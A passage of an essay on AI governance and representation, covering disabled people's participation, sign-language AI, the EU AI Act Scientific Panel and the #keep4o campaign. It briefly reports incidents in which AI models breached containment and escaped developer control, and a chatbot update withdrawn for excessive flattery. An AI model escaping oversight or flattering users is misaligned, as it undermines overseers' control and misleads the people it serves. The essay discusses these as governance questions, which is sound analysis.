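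Average test results can hide how poorly a system works for the same people. The Inclusive Design Research Centre recommends that developers test at the statistical edges and report the worst accuracy for any subgroup alongside the average. In the phone example, the office would see 20% next to 99.1%, which would be hard to overlook. But someone must first think of people with speech impairments as a subgroup, and the figure means little for very small groups. The centre warns that reviewers often dismiss harm to such people as "statistically insignificant or merely anecdotal".

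This leads to the last argument:

1. AI systems, and most tests of them, work with averages and totals.
2. These can hide severe harm to small groups, even groups that the data represent in proportion.
3. So an AI body needs a source of evidence that does not average people, and the obvious one is people from the groups at risk.

This is a strong argument against relying on user surveys or majority votes, where the same 1% would again be outnumbered. It supports seats for affected people less strongly than its advocates suggest. An umbrella organisation represents only its members' common interests, and a committee with two disabled members will probably not include anyone from a group of four people. A complaints office required to investigate even a single well-documented failure might do more for that group.

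Statistical discrimination can also affect people who aren't disabled, such as someone who speaks a rare dialect or has an unusual work history. Disabled people are especially exposed to it because they differ so much from one another. Wald, whom Duell-Piening also quotes, calls disability "the most heterogeneous" of the characteristics that British equality law protects.

### Replacing interpreters in courts and hospitals

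In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced SL2T, a model that turns sign language into text, in *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026). It was released first on Google's Pixel 11 phones, for American Sign Language. DataNorth's *Google DeepMind releases SL2T* reports that a committee of deaf organisations and experts worked with the company to evaluate the model and assess its impact. The headline of Glenn's (2026) article gives the intended limit: *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool 'Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication'*.

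Buyers may not respect such a limit. According to Venade, vendors often offer sign language AI as "low-cost, large-scale replacements" for human interpreters, just as laws are starting to require more accessibility. *Call for Deaf-led approach to sign language AI procurement*, published by About Access, reports that Cambridge University researchers found British public services already buying such systems without adequate deaf involvement. The researchers also found that deaf people were more often testing finished products than helping to design them. There is much less evidence that courts or hospitals have replaced interpreters outright. De Meulder has only anecdotal reports, from a few European countries, of services pointing young deaf adults to speech-to-text apps once their interpreting hours run out.

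Deaf signers know things about AI interpreting that a hospital's purchasing department probably does not. For example, facial expressions carry part of a sign language's grammar. A human interpreter who is unsure of a sign stops and asks, which prompted someone to ask the British Deaf Association, "If you ask the AI interpreter questions, can they reply?" Deaf Europeans in interviews that De Meulder cites considered more than the stakes. They would accept AI for short, one-way or spontaneous exchanges where little depended on the result, but wanted a human interpreter for anything long, two-way or planned in advance. A standards committee could turn those preferences into a rule. But *AI and British Sign Language* (2025), by RNID, a British charity for deaf people, found that nobody, in Britain or elsewhere, had yet held a deliberative dialogue on the subject with ordinary signers. RNID suspects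 that most would accept an avatar for public transport information but perhaps not for a cancer diagnosis.

Both the government and interpreters have conflicts of interest. Government departments are the largest buyers of sign language interpreting in Britain, so the state, which makes the rules for AI, would save money if machines replaced interpreters. The British Deaf Association fears that vendors will sell departments systems that sound cheap but prove expensive. Interpreters' jobs are at stake. Most interpreters are hearing, and De Meulder writes that deaf people frequently see them as gatekeepers who are unaware of their own power. An interpreters' association that opposes AI may be right, but it is still a proxy for deaf people.

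Some deaf people would gladly stop using interpreters. One highly educated deaf European told De Meulder that AI "might finally free us from this system", with its logistics and loss of privacy, but added that saying so openly would cause a storm. A court that imposes an avatar makes the decision for the deaf person, as does a clinic that insists on an interpreter for someone who would rather type. Venade's declaration of principles therefore calls for a real choice between good options, with no AI imposed as a substitute.

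Yet one person's choice can limit another's. De Meulder uses the term "slippery slope rights" for cases where institutions gradually normalise something that deaf communities first rejected. Deaf people objected to interpreting by video link in hospitals, but health care providers now consider it acceptable in some medical situations. If patients who read well choose an app, the hospital may stop booking interpreters for patients who do not. Individual consent cannot prevent that, so somebody has to negotiate the rule for everyone. This is probably the best reason for giving an organisation of deaf people a seat as well as asking each patient.

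Sign language systems can also score well on average while failing Black signers, users of regional dialects or people whose other disabilities affect their signing. Developers often train these systems on broadcasts with interpreters, who are mostly hearing and do not sign as deaf people do among themselves. The systems are therefore likely to work best for deaf people who are used to adjusting their signing for interpreters. If a hospital recruits its test volunteers from this group, it will get a high score that may not hold for other deaf patients.

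The alternative to AI is often no interpreter. SignHealth, a British deaf health charity, lists a news story about a patient who believed for two days that they had HIV because there was no interpreter. An imperfect AI system might have been better than none. This is a fair argument against a ban, and people who have gone without an interpreter are well placed to judge when it applies.

Hearing patients who do not speak the local language are in a similar position to deaf patients. Emerson (2026), in *Lost in translation*, presents AI translation in an emergency department as good news, and reasons that what works there can work almost anywhere. These patients also know when a translation has gone wrong, depend on a hospital that wants to save money, and may speak a language too rare to affect the average. But De Meulder notes that authorities usually treat interpreting for migrants as a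 stopgap until they learn the language, while deaf people use it all their lives. That gives deaf people more reason and more time to organise around it. The British Deaf Association can follow a hospital's policy for decades, while many of the migrants who needed an interpreter this year will no longer need one by the time the next contract is signed.

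## The case for experts and elected governments

One argument for leaving AI rules to elected governments and their expert advisers is that legislatures already represent everyone, including deaf people. The British Deaf Association, by contrast, has spoken for deaf signers for decades without being elected by the general public. Another argument is that much AI oversight requires technical skill and has to keep up with a fast-moving industry.

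### The electoral mandate

*Political Representation*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that elections authorise representatives and let voters hold them to account. A voter who dislikes how her member of parliament handled AI in hospitals can vote for someone else at the next election. She has no such power over a disability organisation unless she belongs to it, even though its advice may affect her taxes or how long she waits for a doctor.

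Reserved seats, which only members or nominees of a named group may fill, also give some citizens a say on top of their vote. Other groups can reasonably ask for the same, and a legislature can at least weigh these claims by counting votes. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999) accepts part of this argument. She writes that a right-handed politician who would lose enough votes by ignoring left-handers already has sufficient reason to vote for their interests. She still defends letting groups represent themselves in some circumstances.

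Voters' power to remove politicians should reassure large groups more than small ones. People with an uncommon speech impairment are too few to vote many politicians out of office, and lawmakers may never have heard of their problem.

The electoral mandate also weakens as lawmakers delegate. European voters elect the European Parliament, which passed the AI Act together with national governments. The Commission then asks standards bodies to write the details, and voters choose neither the engineers on those committees nor the companies that employ them. The electoral argument is a good reason to give a parliament more authority than a disability organisation, but it doesn't justify giving these committees more.

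Some people still rule others under elected government. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe elected representation as one controversial way of selecting rulers. Its defenders therefore have to show that it works better than the alternatives.

Democracies sometimes take decisions away from elected politicians on purpose. The philosopher Philip Pettit's main example, in *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), is interest rates, which governments routinely let central banks set so that politicians cannot set them with the next election in mind. He expects such bodies to justify their decisions under strict guidelines that all political sides have accepted. On this view, a legislature can set the aims of AI policy and leave much of the rest to people who understand the technology.

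### The European Union's 60 experts

The AI Act set up a body of this kind, the Scientific Panel, which advises national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit. The panel advises mainly on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June.

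The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for choosing the experts. Candidates need up-to-date scientific, technical or "sociotechnical" expertise. They cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. They serve for two years, in a personal capacity. They also sign a confidentiality declaration because they may see trade secrets, which would be difficult for a delegate who had to report back to an organisation.

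One of the panel's tasks is to advise on which models pose a "systemic risk", which puts extra duties on the provider, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens would therefore use about 1.2 × 10^25 operations and exceed the threshold.

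The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. This takes more judgement, and the panel can prompt the Commission to do it by issuing a "qualified alert", which needs a majority of the panel's members, or 31 out of 60. An alert can also lead the Commission to demand documents or evaluate the model. Few members of the public or leaders of disability organisations could say whether a company had tested its model properly.

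The AI Act scientific panel met on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which AI companies had lost control of their models. By late November, members had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to account for every case in which a model had breached containment and say what they had changed since.

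That was fairly quick, but the Commission took almost a year to appoint anyone to the panel after inviting applications on 16 June 2025. It could have consulted every disability federation in Europe in that time. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) complained that the most demanding obligations depended on what providers declared about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check. The need to act quickly is a good reason not to consult widely during an incident, but a poor reason to exclude affected people from drafting rules that take years to write.

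### Resembling people and acting for them

Defenders of the panel can say that it looks after deaf people's interests even though it has no deaf members. Whether that counts as representing them depends on what representation means. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished standing for people from acting for them. One way to stand for people is to share their defining characteristic or experience, as a deaf committee member does with deaf people. This is descriptive representation. Acting for people, which Pitkin called substantive representation, means advancing their interests, which someone quite unlike them can do.

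Pitkin gives the example of a man who goes to a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with numbers. When a decision comes up, it would be silly for the representative to ask what Jones would do, because Jones would give up in despair and probably choose wrongly. Similarly, a hearing lawyer who wins deaf patients the right to an interpreter does more for them than a deaf committee member who never speaks.

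This counts against any version of "nothing about us without us" that asks only for members of the group to be present. But experts do not automatically pass Pitkin's other test. *Political Representation*, an article in the journal *Raisons politiques*, explains that substantive representation also means responding to people's wishes, so a representative is neither an independent expert nor someone who only carries out instructions. The panel's members are not allowed to take instructions from anyone, and nothing obliges them to find out what deaf people want, so they are not deaf people's representatives, even if their advice is excellent.

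In a Central European University thesis, Hardos argues that experts should not be thought of as political representatives. He compares their role to that of courts that review legislation. The comparison suits the panel quite well, since an alert makes the Commission look at a model but does not decide the outcome.

The Commission considered nationality and gender as well as expertise when it chose the panel. Each EU country should have at least one national on it, provided suitable people apply, and may have no more than three. The less represented gender is preferred when candidates are equally qualified. Descriptive representation evidently has a place even on a panel of experts, at least for these two traits.

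### When Mansbridge would pay the costs

Mansbridge agrees with Pitkin that the main test of representatives is whether they advance people's interests, but she argues that representatives sometimes do this better when they resemble the people they represent. Her reasoning depends on two functions of democracy, aggregation and deliberation. Aggregation settles conflicts between interests by counting votes, and politicians of any background can do it if they fear the voters. Deliberation works out what the interests are and which policy would serve them, and a representative's own experience is harder to replace there. Critics had mockingly asked whether left-handers should have representatives too. Mansbridge answers that they should when their perspective matters, for instance in discussions of how to design surgical instruments.

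She names four conditions that make descriptive representation worth some cost:

- Distrust or inattention prevents a group from communicating well with the people who usually represent it.
- The group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that the issue is new and parties and candidates have not taken positions on it.
- Society once considered the group unfit to rule.
- Members of the group do not regard the government as legitimate.

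Her best example of uncrystallized interests comes from 1993, when Carol Moseley-Braun was the only Black member of the US Senate. A colleague had amended an unrelated bill to renew the design patent on an emblem featuring the Confederate flag. Moseley-Braun noticed the amendment, objected, and defeated it by persuading enough senators to change their votes. Voters could not have asked her about it beforehand because nobody knew it would come up.

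Choosing a legislature by lottery would probably produce less able lawmakers, but Mansbridge expects almost no loss of talent from reserving some places for groups that society has kept out for reasons unrelated to ability. Someone must then decide which groups deserve those places. Mansbridge would ask whether a group has fewer representatives than chance would produce, whether its members think they can represent themselves, and whether dominant groups ever deliberately obstructed them.

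Mansbridge considers essentialism the greatest drawback of choosing representatives from the group they represent. Essentialism is the assumption that all members of a group share some essential nature, so that any woman can speak for all women and no man can. Separate representation can also weaken ties across a country or movement, and voters may stop checking on a representative who resembles them. In *Should Workers Represent Workers?* (2015), Mansbridge adds that choosing representatives this way draws attention to legislators' backgrounds and away from their ability and desire to make good policy.

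Mansbridge therefore preferred arrangements that are easy to change, such as party targets or training for candidates, to permanent quotas. She also thought that one representative was rarely enough. A single member can raise a fact but cannot show how members of the group disagree or sit on every subcommittee, and would struggle to defend an unpopular view alone. In *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited* (2023), she is much more favourable to some gender quotas outside the United States. She still thinks the four conditions apply in most cases, but concedes that she had paid too little attention to situations in which only power can counteract power.

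### An interpreting rule and a risk classification

Mansbridge's conditions could favour reserved seats for a rule on when a hospital may use AI in place of a sign language interpreter, but not for a decision on whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

| Condition | AI interpreting in hospitals | Systemic risk of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Strong: hearing officials, vendors and researchers have often decided for deaf people | Present, but between the public and AI companies, not between one group and everyone else |
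| Uncrystallized interests | Yes: ordinary signers have had little chance to discuss it | Yes: the problem is new and most voters have no settled view |
| History of being thought unfit | Yes: schools long forbade many deaf children to sign | No: the risk falls on the population at large |
| Low legitimacy | Likely where authorities buy systems without asking deaf people | Possible, but not in any particular group |

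Interests are uncrystallized on both AI sign-language interpreting and loss of control over AI models, but descriptive representation helps only with interpreting. A deaf committee member can draw on years of interpreted appointments to predict what other signers would think of a system they have not tried. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of a model escaping its developers' control, and being a typical citizen does not help someone check an estimate of training compute.

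The drawbacks of reserved seats also differ between the two decisions. The interpreting rule clearly concerns deaf signers, and appointing several with different backgrounds would reduce the danger of treating one as typical. For the risk classification, someone would first have to choose among groups that face roughly equal risk from the model. Mansbridge's approach therefore supports seats for deaf signers on the interpreting rule but gives little support to reserved seats on the classification.

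Deaf signers can also appeal to a treaty, the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Mansbridge (2023), writing mainly about Indigenous peoples, accepts that a treaty right to representation should prevail whatever her four conditions imply. But the Convention promises consultation and involvement, not seats, so it only partly supports their claim to representation.

The same body can face both kinds of decision. At its November meeting, the Scientific Panel also discussed work on harmful manipulation. If members had to judge whether a chatbot manipulates people with intellectual disabilities, most of Mansbridge's conditions would apply, and a panel without anyone from that group would be poorly equipped to decide. It would make more sense to choose participants for each task than to choose them once for the whole panel.

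### Experience as expertise, and how much risk to accept

Moore (2020), in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, complains that discussions of experts in politics too often treat pure rule by experts as the alternative to democracy. He finds it more useful to ask how to fit expertise into democratic institutions. Advocates for affected people can go further and claim to be experts themselves. Mansbridge writes of "experiential knowledge", and the Commission's rules count knowledge of AI's impacts, fundamental rights and equality as relevant expertise.

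The claim is sound within limits. People can know from experience that a failure exists without knowing how common it is or how to fix it. The panel already allows outside groups to give evidence, since three members can request a hearing with them. But witnesses mostly answer the questions members ask, so experience may justify more than a chance to give evidence. Moseley-Braun could object to the flag because she was in the Senate when it came up, and nobody would have thought to call her as a witness.

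The other reply is that experts can estimate a risk, but their expertise does not settle how much of it to accept. Suppose all 60 members agree that there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous. A member who thinks missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as investigating a harmless one should vote for an alert only if the chance is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A member who thinks it is a hundred times as bad should vote for an alert if the chance is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. The first should therefore vote against an alert and the second for one, even though they agree on the facts. The legal test is whether the panel has "reason to suspect" a risk, and it does not specify whose ratio to use.

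The Commission seems to accept that AI safety is not purely technical, since it has a separate ethics group, whose advice appeared in November 2026 as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. But appointed ethicists have no more of a mandate than appointed engineers. When a risk falls on everyone, as it does with general-purpose models, an elected legislature has the best claim to set the ratio. This reply therefore supports the claim of parliaments more than that of advocacy groups. Deaf patients have a stronger claim than those groups, because they bear most of the harm when a hospital's AI interpreter makes a mistake.

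### What evidence could settle

Some of this dispute is about facts, such as whether people communicate better with representatives who resemble them. The answer varies by group. Mansbridge cites Claudine Gay's finding that Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if the representative was Black. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study with women and found no such effect. A researcher could make the same comparison between deaf and hearing officials.

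Whether reserved seats make a technical body less competent is also a factual question. Mansbridge saw no noticeable loss of skill in legislatures that had drawn districts or party lists to include more women and minorities. That is weak evidence about a panel that evaluates AI models, because legislators can rely on specialist staff, while the panel's members are the specialists. A standards body could learn more by asking both its engineers and a group of affected people to predict problems with the same draft, then checking which predictions came true in use. Other public bodies offer some evidence on whether members in reserved seats change decisions.

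Evidence could not settle other parts of the dispute. Two people could agree on every result and still disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one dangerous model, or about whether a good rule wrongs people who had no part in writing it.

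## The objection that AI users are not one group

Whoever fills a committee seat reserved for affected people has to represent others. At an institution such as Fairview, it was clear who those others were. Staff had a record of every resident, one set of managers ran the residents' lives, no resident could leave without permission, and most had much the same grievance.

More than a billion people use AI, and nobody has a list of them. They differ in country, income and what they use it for. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed American adults who use the internet and found that 27% had significant social or emotional interactions with AI systems. A third of those people, or about 9% of everyone surveyed, considered the AI a friend. People who see a chatbot as a friend have a reason to care about its personality that someone who only uses it to fix spreadsheets does not.

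Users also want opposite things from the same system. A novelist wants a chatbot to write a convincing murderer, while a school would prefer that it refuse. Users' interests can also conflict with those of people subject to AI. A landlord may want a screening tool to reject every doubtful applicant, while an honest tenant with an unusual record wants it to be less strict.

The disability movement's rules give rights to organisations that speak for a group. An organisation can do that only if its members agree on enough to give it instructions and can replace leaders who ignore those instructions. AI users as a whole don't agree on enough and have no power to replace leaders, so a seat reserved for "AI users" would go to someone who spoke for themselves or for the few users who had organised. The objection is to applying these rules to AI users, whose interests may still matter a great deal.

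### Five conditions for a constituency

A constituency is a group with known members and enough shared interest to choose spokespeople and hold them to account. The comparison with Fairview suggests five conditions to look for:

- **Known membership.** Someone can say who belongs to the group and can reach them.
- **A common authority.** The same body makes the decisions that matter to the members.
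- **Dependence without exit.** Members cannot escape those decisions at a price they can afford.
- **Shared interest.** Members mostly want the same thing on the questions the body decides.
- **Means to choose and remove spokespeople.** Members can appoint someone to speak for them and get rid of that person later.

A constituency is defined partly by membership, shared interest and control over spokespeople. People are more likely to form one when they are under a common authority and have no exit. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "exit", leaving an organisation that is getting worse, and "voice", staying to complain. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites studies of online platforms in which collective protest was more likely when users had a lot to lose by leaving and the platform had made its decision alone.

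| Condition | Residents of an institution | Subscribers to a general chatbot | Benefit claimants scored by an algorithm | Blind people who rely on AI image description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known membership | Yes: staff kept records | Partly: the company has a list, but subscribers cannot see it | Partly: the agency has a list, but claimants may not know it scores them | Partly: no full list, but blind people's organisations have members |
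| Common authority | Yes: the managers | Yes: the company | Yes: the agency | No: several companies make the apps |
| Dependence without exit | Yes | Usually not: rivals exist, though habits are hard to move | Yes, unless they give up the money | Partly: they can change apps but may struggle without one |
| Shared interest | Strong on pay, freedom and leaving | Weak on most questions | Strong on errors, reasons and appeals, weaker on speed | Strong on accuracy, weaker on whether to describe strangers' faces |
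| Means to choose and remove spokespeople | No, until self-advocates organised | No | Rarely | Yes: organisations with elected leaders |

None of the four groups meets every condition. The residents come closest, but they lacked organisations of their own, which General Comment No. 7 is mostly about, and parents and professionals spoke for them. Claimants are in nearly the same position today. Blind people have a weaker case on authority and exit, because they can complain to several companies and switch between them, but they have had their own organisations for generations, and a standards body could ask these for a nominee.

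Subscribers to a single chatbot clearly meet only one of the conditions, which is being subject to a common authority. AI users as a whole do not meet even that condition, because no single company or government makes the decisions for all of them.

### Why "affected" keeps widening

An alternative is to include everyone a decision affects, regardless of group membership. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." This is close to the disability movement's slogan. *The Right to AI* (2025) bases part of its case for public participation on the same idea, because AI systems influence who gets a loan or a university place.

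The political scientist Robert Dahl's 1970 version of the principle is the usual starting point. He thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw a problem with it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle does lead to a conclusion like this. Lagerspetz reconstructs the argument in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015).

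Suppose a benefits agency can afford one AI system and must decide whether to use it for housing claims or disability claims. If only the people the decision actually affects may take part, the agency cannot know whom to ask until it has decided. If it chose housing, disability claimants would have had no right to a say, even though they had a stake in the choice. The agency can avoid this problem by including everyone either option might affect.

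But the same money could instead pay for nurses, a road or foreign aid, so patients, drivers and people abroad may also have a stake. Somebody also has to decide which options to consider, and that decision could affect anyone. Goodin concluded that the principle would in theory give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He accepted that this was impractical and suggested looking for the closest workable arrangement.

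Lagerspetz thinks Goodin read the principle correctly, but that this reading makes it useless for its original purpose, which was to show where to draw the boundaries of a decision-making group. In Goodin's ideal, there are no boundaries. The next largest group is not automatically the next best, either. If a worldwide vote on an AI standard is a bad idea, the same reasons may count equally against a European one. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) still defends the narrower version of the principle, "all actually affected", against Goodin's charge of incoherence. But a general-purpose AI model, which almost anyone can use for almost anything, comes close to Goodin's limiting case.

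Goodin saw no harm in including too many people. He reasoned that if a million people with nothing at stake joined the vote on a decision affecting 1,000 others, their votes would be more or less random and would cancel out. Lagerspetz replied that people often vote on trivial interests or old prejudices.

Even if Goodin were right about the voters, their votes would not reliably cancel out. If a million people voted by coin toss, the gap between the two sides would have a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, so the 1,000 affected people, voting unanimously, would lose about one time in six. If each of the million had even a 50.1% chance of voting against them, the affected people would lose about five times in six.

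Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, similarly worries that asking random samples of the public about AI can dilute the concerns of the people with most at stake. She also criticizes projects that consult only users, because an AI system can harm people who never use it. She advises starting with those most likely to be harmed, without claiming that they represent everybody.

One way to follow this advice is to give people influence in proportion to their stake. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) examines this idea for voting, and Fung and Gray point out that some institutions already come near it. A parent-teacher association, for example, is open to the parents and teachers of one school but not to the neighbours. The difficulty is measuring each person's stake, since a committee would have to decide how much more an AI scoring system matters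 to a claimant whose rent depends on it than to a taxpayer who pays for the mistakes.

Another way is to include only the people a rule binds, which theorists call the all-subjected principle. It has worked well in arguments about the vote. Olympe de Gouges, a feminist of the French Revolution, argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. But the principle has a perverse result for technical standards. A standard sets requirements for manufacturers, so a literal reading would give every seat to the companies, whose engineers already sit on the committees.

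Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the all-affected principle, as a tripwire that should prompt an investigation when a decision seriously harms people who had no influence over it. An AI oversight body could adopt this now because it requires no list of members or spokesperson, but it would not settle who gets a seat.

### Ten characteristics and 1,024 kinds of user

A committee of 20 could not include a representative of every kind of user. Each yes-or-no characteristic, such as whether someone is disabled, is under 18, pays for the service or uses it at work, doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten characteristics make 1,024 combinations, and 20 make more than a million. Even with ten, a committee of 20 people, each representing a different combination, would cover less than 2% of them.

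The combinations would also differ enormously in size. If each of the ten characteristics applied to one person in ten, independently of the others, about 350 million out of a billion users would have none of them, and the expected number with all ten would be 0.1.

The number of possible combinations of traits among AI users is a weaker objection than it seems. Voters in any country are just as varied, and nobody thinks a parliament needs a member for every combination. Most rules divide people by only one or two traits at a time, and a small committee can cover those divisions well.

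Six people are enough to include every combination of any two of the ten characteristics. One of the six has none of them. The other five can form exactly ten different trios, so each characteristic can belong to a different trio. For any two characteristics, the committee then has someone with both, someone with only the first, someone with only the second, and someone with neither.

Such a committee would be hard to recruit, and it would still not be representative in the sense that matters here, because no one could hold its members to account. This is a bigger problem than the shortage of seats. A deaf teenager on the committee could describe her own experience, but she could not commit other deaf teenagers to anything, and they could not remove her. Assuming that she speaks for them because she resembles them is the essentialism that Mansbridge warned about.

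### Local participation and global systems

Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation versus scale* that the difficulty comes from the difference between how communities take part in decisions and how companies build AI. Participation usually happens in a particular place, among people who know or can get to know one another, while commercial AI operates across the world. The paper identifies three fault lines between the two.

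Companies centralise development rather than distributing it as participatory projects do. They also deal with "calculable" publics, whereas participatory projects work with publics that identify themselves. A company can count its customers aged 18 to 24, for instance, but those customers have never met and probably don't think of themselves as a group the way members of a tenants' union do. Companies also tend to value public input as a means to something else, such as a better product, while communities tend to value having a say for its own sake.

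The distinction between calculable and self-identified publics is the most relevant to constituencies. It explains why a company can hold detailed data on a billion people and still have no one to negotiate with.

General-purpose models add another obstacle. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (Suresh, Tseng et al., 2024) observes that participatory methods depend on context, but that developers deliberately build these models for no particular context. Deaf patients can say a good deal about an app in their hospital, but it is much harder for them to say what they want from a model that also writes software and marks essays.

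Young and colleagues consider these tensions "not irresolvable but contingent". AI reached its present scale because companies invested heavily in its infrastructure, and they argue that participation needs an infrastructure of its own. This seems right about cost, and it is a fair answer to the claim that participation cannot grow. *Participatory AI* (2025) reports that some participatory projects have already grown, though it also cites a finding that most of the recent work informs or consults people without shifting the power to decide.

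Money could pay for meetings in a thousand towns, but the people attending might well disagree, and somebody would then have to combine their views. Organising people around a particular use of AI, such as one agency's scoring system, is therefore probably easier than organising them around the underlying model.

### Disabled people were not one group either

Defenders of the slogan have a good answer to much of this objection. Disabled people differ from one another at least as much as people in most populations do, and their interests can conflict. Wheelchair users need dropped kerbs, for example, while many blind people rely on the edge of a kerb to tell where the road begins. The movement accommodated these differences by forming separate organisations, and its umbrella organisations speak only on matters their members have agreed.

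The common identity was also partly a product of organising. An observer applying the five conditions to Fairview in 1960 would have found that the residents had no spokespeople and no way to choose any, and might even have doubted that they shared an interest, because some did unpaid work bathing and feeding others. The observer would naturally have concluded that parents should speak for them. By 1975, after clubs, weekend courses and conferences in several countries, that conclusion would have looked foolish.

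The lack of a constituency today is therefore weak evidence that there can never be one. In the volume that Fung and Gray introduce, the political theorist Mark Warren goes further and argues that the all-affected principle sometimes calls for creating constituencies where none exist.

The comparison is limited, though, because self-advocates could build on a label that officials had given them all, and many had lived in the same buildings for years. An agency that scores benefit claimants also puts people in categories, but it rarely puts them in contact with one another. A claimant whom the system marks as high risk may not know that the category exists, let alone who else is in it, and the category may change when the agency updates the software. Anyone trying to organise these claimants would first have to get the agency to tell them how it had classified them.

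Another reply is that the objection focuses on customers, while many people subject to AI are more like residents of an institution. A claimant, a prisoner whom an algorithm scores for parole, or a warehouse worker under automated monitoring deals with one authority and cannot easily leave it.

In "Proximity Principle, Adieu", a chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin argues that neighbours had reason to vote together because living close together used to make their dealings with one another more frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain. He now wants political rights to follow those four features wherever they occur. A claimant's dealings with a scoring agency are narrow, but they are frequent, deep and certain. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe twice a month has no comparable relationship with the company.

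This reply works for particular programmes but much less well for AI in general. Claimants in one country may be a constituency for the agency that scores them, but that doesn't mean they share much with parolees or warehouse workers, or that these groups could together choose one person to sit on an international standards committee. To do that, they would need to form federations, as disabled people did.

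### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Subscribers to a chatbot have the least in common of the four groups in the table, yet some of them did organise. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. This was its second attempt to retire the model, and this time it did not reverse the decision. Some business and education customers kept limited access until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

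Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. One person who used it as a creative partner called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Lai argues that the loss of choice turned these separate complaints into a common demand for rights, but the data show only that language about lost choice and language about rights tended to occur together.

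A larger study covers the whole campaign up to March 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 48% made a specific demand. Among those:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
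| Stop or reverse changes to how the model behaves | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Give fair notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term or let users run it themselves | 4% |
| Compensate users | 1% |

A post could contain more than one demand. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the demands and had not finished checking its reliability, so the percentages may not be exact. Even so, the demands form a more coherent programme than one would expect from strangers who share only a subscription.

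The campaign was also still active eight months after the retirement, when a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, while keeping its data and training methods secret. The proposal appears in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

So chatbot users can organise, at least when one company takes away something they value. It is much less clear whom they spoke for. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each. OpenAI had said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. If that is a share of all users, it understates the model's popularity, because people on the free plan could not select it. Even at 0.1%, every 100 million users would include 100,000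 who chose GPT-4o each day, far more than ever posted under the hashtag.

Anyone could join the campaign by posting the hashtag, so it had no formal membership that could vote its spokespeople out. Some people also had reasons to want GPT-4o retired. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model in April 2025 because the update flattered users too much, and it presented reduced emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. Someone whose brother had come to depend on a flattering chatbot would have had an equal interest in the decision but no reason to post #keep4o.

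The protesters' account of what they had lost is also open to question. Many described the newer models as cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint and found that empathy was not what had changed. Users may well have noticed a real change and described it wrongly. That is a good reason to listen to them, but it doesn't justify letting them decide the remedy.

In a press release citing a survey of 604 people, the #keep4o community warned that retiring GPT-4o would disproportionately harm disabled users. The *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report* gives some support for this, since disabled respondents reported a larger average improvement in their lives than others did (4.14 points versus 3.10).

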